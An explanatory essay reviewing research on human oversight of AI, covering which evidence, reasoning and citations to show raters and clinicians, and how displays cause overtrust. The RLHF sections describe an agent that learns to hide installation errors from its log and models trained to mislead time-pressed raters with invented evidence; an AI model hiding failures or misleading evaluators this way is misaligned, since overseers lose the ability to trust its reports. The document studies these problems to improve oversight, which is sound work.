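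Training may not teach clinicians whether a model's evidence overlaps with their own. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* proposes that clinicians should at least know how ranking patients differs from giving accurate probabilities, what alert thresholds mean, and that false alarms are inevitable. Its list doesn't include overlap in evidence.

It would be more useful for developers to report a model's accuracy before clinicians' first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues did, alongside the usual figure. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly argues that evidence from after clinicians recognise a problem doesn't support using a model before they recognise it. A doctor who knew that the first Epic model's AUC fell to 0.47 by this measure would have good reason not to treat its alerts as a second opinion.

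The software could use the times already in the record to show each patient's score before and after the first order, such as "4 before your orders, 8 after". This would prompt the doctor to check for a new vital sign or test result before changing her mind. It wouldn't prove that the orders caused the rise, because the patient might have gotten worse in the same 20 minutes. None of these sepsis evaluations tested such a message, and the radiologists' double-counting is a reason to test it before relying on it.

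## Which parts of an AI assistant's work should a rater see?

Raters who grade a language model's work often have less information than the model had. The model may have searched the web, read long documents or run commands on a computer, while the rater sees only the result. One remedy is to show raters more. Experiments on fact-checking suggest that showing them evidence is fairly safe, but that also showing them an AI's reasoning and verdict makes them worse at catching its mistakes.

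### Rewarding what looks good

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards outputs the second scores highly. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what this process rewards when raters see only part of what the model did.

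In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent has to install a graphics driver and then a software package called CUDA, and the rater reads a log of its work. The agent can install CUDA with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. Installing the driver alone is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails, the total is −4. Hiding the failure carries a further penalty, say 1 point, which lowers the total to −5.

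When the log mentions only the driver, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that it hid one. She then values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 points. If CUDA installs successfully 80% of the time, the agent's options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
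| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Installs CUDA and reports errors | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Hiding errors is slightly worse than reporting them, but the rater scores it higher, because a failure that would have gotten −4 gets 0.4 when the error is hidden. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide errors. It would not do so if the rater could see the error messages. If she can't see them, reporting errors would score higher only if she were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors conceals a failure.

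That much suspicion can also lead the agent to make the wrong choice. If CUDA installs only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point. But a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure values that log at −4.4. The agent gets a better rating from her by attempting the CUDA installation and openly reporting any failure, even though this is worth −1 on average.

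The general result follows from a simple identity:

average value to the rater = true average value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If the behaviour that looks best to raters is not actually the best, the rater values it more than the best behaviour even though its true value is lower. The last two terms must account for the difference. Compared with the best behaviour, the rater either overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification because the agent has given up something of real value to make a good impression. Hiding errors is deceptive inflation, and the pointless attempt to install CUDA is overjustification. The theorem assumes that what the agent did fully determines what the rater sees. A rater who knew exactly how the agent tends to behave and reasoned perfectly would be right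 on average, but real raters don't have that knowledge.

A developer who can't show raters everything might try to correct for what the raters believe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand. Raters thought the hand had grasped a ball and approved, but it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew about this mistake could treat the approval as approval of grasping. However, Lang and colleagues proved that ratings may leave it unclear what raters want even when the developer knows their beliefs exactly. For example, a successful CUDA installation looks the same to raters whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the developer can't learn from the ratings how much they mind the suppression. In four small simulations, correcting for beliefs produced the best behaviour three times,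 and Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck.

Other researchers would have an AI examine what the rater can't. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that reads an agent's whole record and flags suspected deception, while a separate verifier checks each flag against the record.

Raters' private information offers only limited protection. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models an evaluator who has imperfect knowledge of the right answer. A system that doesn't know the answer has an incentive to give a moderate one, which is more likely to fit what the evaluator knows.

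### When raters lack time

Raters can also overlook information they are shown. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage several thousand words long. The answers came from a small language model before and after ordinary RLHF, which used a reward model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Training raised raters' approval by 9.4 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of the earlier answers and 70.2% of the later ones.

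The same thing happened with computer programs, which students had ten minutes to judge and could run themselves. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness. Although nobody had set out to make them misleading, the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests raters tended to use.

The raters had access to everything they needed but lacked the time to find it, so giving them more to read would probably not have helped much. An assistant that picked out the relevant sentences might have, and the Google DeepMind study tested this kind of help.

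### Giving people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues used two AI systems. The Gemini chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024, then called Bard, had written the 1,918 sentences that raters were to check. The fact-checking assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on examples written by people. Three specially trained raters had judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority's answer as correct.

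The assistant alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual online workers without assistance were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among the five or six who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. A developer looking only at these figures might drop the human raters.

But the raters did better than the assistant on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' votes for those 280 sentences and the assistant's answers for the other 1,638, about 92% of which were right. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time, better than either the assistant or the raters alone.

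The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Several other cut-offs below 74% also gave better results than the assistant alone, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. The method depends on the assistant's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, as it was here.

### Ten ways to help a rater

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without assistance, and another saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The other eight saw different combinations of the assistant's search results, the quotations it had selected from them, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

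The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups:

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant's verdict right | Assistant's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the accuracy of unassisted raters as 69.3% in one place, but only 67.3% fits the breakdown by right and wrong verdicts.

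Raters' overall accuracy improved significantly only when the assistant showed them evidence without its reasoning or verdict. This helped when the assistant's verdict was right, and accuracy rose slightly, but not significantly, when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and a verdict helped raters more when the assistant was right, but made them much less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to significant overtrust. Showing the verdict alone did not, although raters were somewhat less accurate when it was wrong.

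Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, and raters who saw them took the longest. So the assistant probably helped by choosing a few relevant sentences from many pages. The two-sided debate neither helped nor caused overtrust. Raters may have ignored it because it had about twice as much text as any other version. The researchers also had not trained the assistant to argue both sides.

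Quotations did little harm partly because an assistant can find good evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Jain and colleagues classified cases by whether the final verdict was right, so some of the "wrong" cases contain accurate and relevant quotations. A rater who sees only those quotations can still reach the right answer.

Raters overtrusted the assistant even though the researchers told them it could make mistakes and repeated on the display that its information could mislead. Overtrust also persisted in a further test, where raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The incentive made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences that the assistant got wrong, but raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did far worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same incentive.

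The evidence that reasoning with a verdict does harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. Even if none of the nine kinds of assistance had any effect, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance that at least one would differ from no assistance by as much as the quotations did. When the assistant was wrong, reasoning with a verdict made a difference that was far less likely to arise by chance.

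### When a verdict helps

Whether raters should see a verdict depends on how often the assistant is right in the cases they receive. Based on the accuracy figures in the table, adding reasoning and a verdict to the quotations improves ratings only if the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. It was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, so the quotations alone worked better.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. If raters responded to the easier sentences as they did to the difficult ones, they would be right about 81% of the time with reasoning and a verdict, compared with 77% with quotations alone. A developer who tested both displays on the full set might therefore choose to show reasoning and a verdict, which does more harm on difficult cases. The assistant alone would be more accurate on the full set than raters with either display,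 and a verdict helps raters most on sentences that a developer could leave to the assistant anyway.

### What a rater's agreement is worth

Jain and colleagues measured raters' accuracy. They didn't measure how much someone who already knows the assistant's verdict learns from a rater's answer, but we can estimate it roughly from the same figures.

Across the 280 sentences, unassisted raters agreed with the assistant 71.3% of the time when it was right and 38.5% of the time when it was wrong. Before any rater checks a sentence, the assistant has a 60.5% chance of being right. By Bayes' rule, one unassisted rater's agreement raises that chance to 74%, and disagreement lowers it to 42%.

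| What the rater saw | Chance the assistant is right if the rater agrees | Chance if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 74% | 42% |
| Search results and quotations | 77% | 33% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 71% | 32% |

Quotations made raters' agreement and disagreement with the assistant more informative. Raters who also saw reasoning and a verdict agreed with the assistant about 74% of the time, compared with 58% for unassisted raters, and their agreement was weaker evidence that the assistant was right. Their disagreement remained informative, perhaps because they disagreed only when they had a good reason. A developer who uses approvals as a safety check should therefore put less weight on those from raters who saw the reasoning and verdict.

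This estimate still doesn't show where the raters' information came from. They could search the web themselves, so some may have had private information from pages the assistant missed. Others may have seen only the assistant's quotations, which are shared information, and interpreted them better than it did. The distinction matters for design because raters who mostly reinterpret the assistant's quotations can't correct a search that missed the crucial page.

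### Practice changes the result

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations, so they could take majority votes. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. An improvement this large suggests that the raters' mistakes were fairly independent, even though they had all seen the same quotations. If the mistakes had been completely independent, a panel of five equally accurate raters would have been right about 90% of the time.

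With these votes for the low-confidence sentences, the combined system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% with unassisted raters' votes and 87.7% for the assistant alone. But the unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, and many of the assisted raters had practised since then.

A later round compared assisted and unassisted raters at the same time. By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, and showing raters quotations did not significantly improve accuracy. Raters who saw everything, including the assistant's confidence, were right on 70.0%, significantly less often than unassisted raters. The combined system was right 90.3% of the time with votes from unassisted raters, 90.5% with votes from raters who saw quotations, and 88.9% with votes from those who saw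 everything.

So practice probably accounts for much of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge it as a possible reason for the high accuracy. Dividing the work by confidence still helped, and showing everything still did harm. Quotations no longer helped, possibly because practised raters had learned to find the same evidence themselves.

These results all come from online workers doing one task. Specialists checking medical or legal answers might need less help finding evidence or be better at spotting a flaw in an argument. It is also easier to separate the evidence from the verdict when checking one sentence than when judging whether a long answer is useful.

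### Passages or explanations?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in an earlier fact-checking experiment with a different AI. In the experiment, 80 online workers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw a short explanation by ChatGPT, which had received the same ten paragraphs and reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

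| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

People who saw the explanation had much less to read than those who read the paragraphs, and on average they were just as accurate. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on those with right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed the errors. Some said the explanations were convincing because they quoted the paragraphs, even where the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

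By these figures, explanations work better than paragraphs only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, close to the 74% for the DeepMind assistant. ChatGPT was above that threshold at 78%, but it was also more accurate than the people who read its explanations. The exact threshold is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

Si and colleagues tried to reduce overtrust by showing people either arguments for and against the claim or the paragraphs along with the explanation. Both methods helped people resist wrong explanations, but neither made them more accurate overall than the paragraphs alone. ChatGPT had based its explanations on those paragraphs, so the explanations gave a careful reader nothing new. They saved time, but people lost much of that saving if they checked an explanation against its source.

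### Evidence next to an explanation

A more recent experiment gives some reason for optimism about explanations closely based on the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Both kinds of explanation referred to specific parts of the evidence.

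People accepted 39.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts when they had an explanation of the verdict, 32.1% when they had an explanation of the certainty, and 35.5% when they had neither. The differences were not statistically significant. Several participants said that comparing the explanation with the documents helped them find errors in the AI's logic.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict DeepMind's. Every participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. When in doubt, participants could choose to do more research instead of using the AI's prediction, whereas the DeepMind raters usually had to commit to an answer. Warren and colleagues also designed their experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small increase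 in overtrust.

The explanations reduced checking. Of the people without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. This did no measurable harm, but the documents were short and the researchers had edited the explanations for quality. It could matter more when an explanation leaves out an important passage, because a rater who doesn't open the document won't find it.

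In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. With the evidence on screen and no time limit, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added a limit of five minutes per claim so that participants would pay attention to the AI's output. A developer who wants independent ratings might prefer the pilot design.

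### Citations that nobody opens

Many chatbots give their evidence as links instead of quotations. Links can make an answer seem more trustworthy even when they don't support it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Adding references increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken or made up.

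In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions. Participants trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, and five citations did not increase trust more than one. For some participants, the researchers replaced the real citations with links taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted these answers less than those with real citations, but still more than answers without any.

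Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Those who checked trusted the answers less. This may have been because people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, rather than because checking made them sceptical.

Random links probably lowered trust in this experiment because some people noticed the links were unrelated to the question. An invented reference with a plausible title is harder to spot, which may be why bad references did as well as good ones in Li and Aral's study. Neither experiment measured whether people accepted more false answers as a result. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people who saw source links relied less on wrong answers, although they opened a link only 22% to 28% of the time. The researchers had checked that the sources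 contained correct information, which a chatbot's user can't assume.

People seem much more likely to read evidence when it is on the screen. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 opened none, though the task may also have encouraged them to check, since it asked them to assess the AI. A rater who has to follow a link and find the relevant passage has a reason to skip the check, especially if she is paid by the hour and has a list of answers to get through.

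The DeepMind assistant displayed its quotations directly, and software checked each one against the search results. This check rules out invented quotations but not selective ones. The assistant chose the quotations while reaching its verdict, so a rater who wasn't shown the verdict still saw the evidence that led to it. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context could be very persuasive, and that people may be less likely to notice the missing context in longer documents.

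The risk would grow if developers trained such an assistant to win raters' approval. Lang and colleagues' result would then apply to the assistant as well as the model it checks. A rater who sees five quotations doesn't know what the assistant left out, and training would favour whichever five made the best impression.

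## Does showing a model's reasoning inform reviewers or persuade them?

A model's reasoning may both inform reviewers and persuade them. It informs a reviewer if it makes her better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and persuades her if it only makes her more willing to accept the model's answer, whether or not it is right. Showing the reasoning probably helps most when she can quickly check a step against a separate source, such as a patient's chart, and least when the problem is something the reasoning leaves out.

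Suppose a model recommends 1,290 mg of a drug. A doctor who sees only that number has to work out the dose herself to find a mistake. If she also sees that the model multiplied 15 mg per kilogram by a weight of 86 kg, she can check the chart, find that the patient weighs 68 kg, and correct the dose to 1,020 mg. Reasoning can also show her where to use information that only she has. If one step assumes that the patient takes no other medicines, and he has just told her about one, she knows which step to change. The radiologists who double-counted had no reasoning to show them what the AI had already taken into account.

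Now suppose that the weight and the arithmetic are right, but the patient's kidneys are failing, so he needs a lower dose. The reasoning omits this. Each step the doctor checks is correct and makes her more confident. If she had worked out the dose herself, she might have begun by asking about his kidneys. Several doctors who read the same reasoning would probably all miss the problem, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that the dose is right.

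Researchers can tell whether explanations inform reviewers or persuade them only if some of the model's answers are wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, advice with explanations raised accuracy, but all of the advice was correct, so participants would have gotten the same score whether they understood the explanations or simply believed them.

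### Judging answers that people can't work out

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who had little chance of checking a model's answers themselves. They showed each of 125 high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes a reasoning trace before it answers, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

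One group of 25 saw only the answers. Two other groups also saw R1's reasoning, one as the full trace and the other as a short summary. The last two groups saw text another model wrote afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other. False trust is the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

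| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by about as much, without raising it for wrong ones. The researchers call both "persuasive but not informative", but that description fits the one-sided arguments better than the traces. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation, which the researchers attribute to the participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

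People who saw two-sided arguments had the lowest rate of false trust and accepted the fewest wrong answers. But their overall accuracy was 60.4%, the same as that of people who saw traces. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in how often people accepted them has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment gives a reason to test two-sided arguments further, but it doesn't establish that they work better.

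The arguments against an answer were also sometimes weak evidence. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the argument against its answer was mainly a list of mistakes someone could have made, such as forgetting to halve a result. Such a list might remind a reader to check the working, but it would be much the same whether or not R1 had made any of those mistakes.

Participants' feeling that they understood the reasoning was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said a trace had helped them see how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of all the answers correctly. When they said it hadn't helped, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They also said one-sided arguments helped them see how the AI reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for traces, although the model that wrote the arguments had no part in producing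 the answers.

Explanations seemed to help only people who couldn't solve the problem at once. Participants who said they might solve it with more time judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, 62% with a trace and 64% with two-sided arguments. Those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% correctly without an explanation, but 64% with a trace and 62% with two-sided arguments. Reading an explanation may have led some of this second group to doubt a correct judgement. These comparisons are rough because participants rated their own knowledge.

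### Planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in an AI's reasoning to find out which ones people would notice. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture and short description of one social situation, along with the AI's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

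Workers first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Planted error | Workers who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
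| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People missed omissions far more often than the other errors. The wording of the question may explain part of this, since a worker who noticed a missing step might not have called it a factual or logical error. But omissions were also the most common fault when Park and colleagues examined reasoning from six vision-language models. AI models that looked for the planted errors had the most trouble with omissions too, so a developer can't assume that a second AI will find what the human reviewer misses.

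Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 answers rest on faulty reasoning, and reviewers reject an answer whenever they report an error. At the rates in the table, about 8% of the answers they approve would still have faulty reasoning if all the faults were contradictions, and about 15% if all were omissions, which is not much better than the 20% before review. A reviewer's private information is also most useful for catching omissions, because a fact that the model never had can't appear in its reasoning.

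Workers who agreed with a verdict also tended to trust the system (correlation 0.82), while those who reported an error tended to agree less (−0.29) and trust less (−0.45). Park and colleagues suggest that people who like a verdict examine the reasoning less closely. That may be right, but the correlations would look similar if people lost trust after noticing an error, as good reviewers should.

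The researchers also varied the tone of the reasoning with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely". A confident tone did not raise agreement or trust, but compared with a neutral tone, it cut by about 39% the odds that a worker would report an error, enough to turn a 50% chance into 38%. A developer who only asked reviewers how much they trusted a system would have missed this effect.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

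Some of the best evidence for showing reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 real cases with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three forms: with little or no explanation, as the first of five ranked possibilities with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

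| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the group shown step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than radiologists without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. The last column supports this when reasoning is compared with the ranked lists, but not when it is compared with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed about 30% of the wrong diagnoses that came with reasoning, and about the same share of those that came with little or no explanation.

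The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because radiologists followed more of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason step by step. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. But they found no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. This was a strict test because it left out the cases where the formats differed most.

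Radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on the quality of the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its reasoning contained a mistake, they accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 91% when the reasoning was also sound. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasoning.

The result for ranked lists shows that offering alternatives differs from arguing against an answer. A doctor who reads five diagnoses may feel that the list includes every possibility. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which people who saw more of the possible causes of a problem were less likely to think of the missing ones.

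### Heat maps and wrong advice

Clinicians often follow wrong advice, whether or not they think it comes from an AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, asked 265 physicians to diagnose eight chest X-rays using written advice. Human experts produced all of the advice, but some physicians saw it labelled as an AI's. Each physician received inaccurate advice on two of the eight cases. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it had the AI label, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of their diagnoses.

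Twenty-eight percent of the radiologists got both of the inaccurate-advice cases wrong, and 28% got both right. Forty-two percent of the physicians in internal and emergency medicine got both wrong, and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues take this as evidence that some physicians are consistently susceptible to bad advice. But if every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each case right, about a quarter would have got both wrong and a quarter both right, close to the actual results. The experiment also had no group without advice, so we can't tell how many of the errors the advice caused.

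*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment that included unaided readings. Radiologists read 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them. The median radiologist found 71% of such cancers unaided but 39% when the AI gave false reassurance, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With that reassurance, radiologists also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. The advice therefore seems to have replaced part of their own search and also affected how they interpreted what they saw.

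Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

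Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether an explanation reveals that an AI is unreliable. Their study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail.

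The participants diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the AI was deliberately biased. One version gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heat maps showing the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the AI.

| AI's predictions | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
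| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Participants were right 73% of the time without AI, and both biased displays made them clearly less accurate. The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit. They may have helped a little, but they fell far short of undoing the harm.

The biased AI's heat maps should have revealed its bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which is a sign of age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the predictions. Participants had the evidence, since they could check the heat map against the X-ray, but they may not have known what a highlighted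 bone implied about the AI, or may not have realised that it was a reason to reject the prediction.

Heat maps had a much better result in a study led by Filippo Pesapane, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI, and then with the AI and heat maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious a mammogram is. When radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before making their own decision, they followed 36.1% of the altered ones without heat maps and 17.8% with them. When they first decided alone, they switched to a wrong recommendation 33.9% of the time without heat maps and 17.2% with them.

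This result is promising, but the design may exaggerate the benefit. The radiologists saw the heat maps in the last round, after they had read the same mammograms twice and seen more of the AI's mistakes. Altering the AI's recommendations may also have made the heat maps more helpful than usual. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original reading, they contained evidence against the altered recommendation. An AI that had really misread a mammogram would tend to produce a heat map that matched its mistake.

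Other results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* covers another experiment, in which doctors in internal and emergency medicine read chest X-rays significantly better with AI annotations on the image, while radiologists improved only slightly. An annotation can help a less experienced reader by showing her something she would have overlooked, even if she learns little about how the AI works.

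### When a transparent model hides an unusual case

Heat maps and written reasoning may give an incomplete picture of how a model works. A linear model avoids this problem because its whole calculation fits in a small table, but seeing that calculation can still make people worse at noticing the model's large errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found this in a series of four experiments with 3,800 people.

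Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some saw how much each feature added to the price, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Others saw only the apartment's features and the model's prediction, which was the same in both displays.

One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which are worth little in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see this calculation stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't, so their estimates were worse. On ordinary apartments, the simple, transparent model made people better at predicting what price it would give, but no better at using its predictions.

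Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, so they didn't notice the odd layout. Participants had also predicted the model's output before giving their own estimates, and those who could see the two-feature model's calculation made the most accurate predictions. When the model was badly wrong, predicting its output accurately could have left them with a misleading number in mind.

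The same pattern appeared when the researchers reduced all the prices to typical US levels. It disappeared in a third experiment, in which participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. The harm returned in the fourth, even though participants no longer had to predict the model's output, so it can't have depended entirely on that step. Some participants in this experiment also saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People's estimates improved with the message, and among those who saw it, people shown the calculation did about as well as those who weren't.

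This is consistent with overload but doesn't prove it, because the message also told people exactly what was wrong. The error was much like the omissions that Park and colleagues planted. A participant who checked the model's arithmetic would have found every number correct, because the mistake was in what the model didn't consider.

### When checking is worth the effort

Reviewers can check a reasoning step only if they have something to compare it with. A doctor, for example, can look up a patient's weight, but most of Palod and colleagues' participants could only judge whether the reasoning sounded right. They accepted about half of the wrong answers, whichever display they saw.

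Checking a trace also has to take less time than doing the task unaided. If a reviewer could find the answer in ten minutes, a trace that takes fifteen minutes to verify saves her time only if she accepts it without verifying it. Traces can be long and repetitive. The one R1 wrote for the integral restated the same symmetry rule several times and ended with remarks on how to format the answer.

A reviewer should make a check if the expected saving is greater than the cost:

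p × d × L > c

A check is worth making when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, d is the chance that the check would find it, L is the time lost if it gets through, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose an error that gets through adds 60 minutes of later work, and a check takes 3 minutes and finds 70% of errors. The check is then worth making if the chance of an error is above about 7%. If the real chance is 20% but a fluent explanation convinces the reviewer that it is 5%, she will skip a check she should have made.

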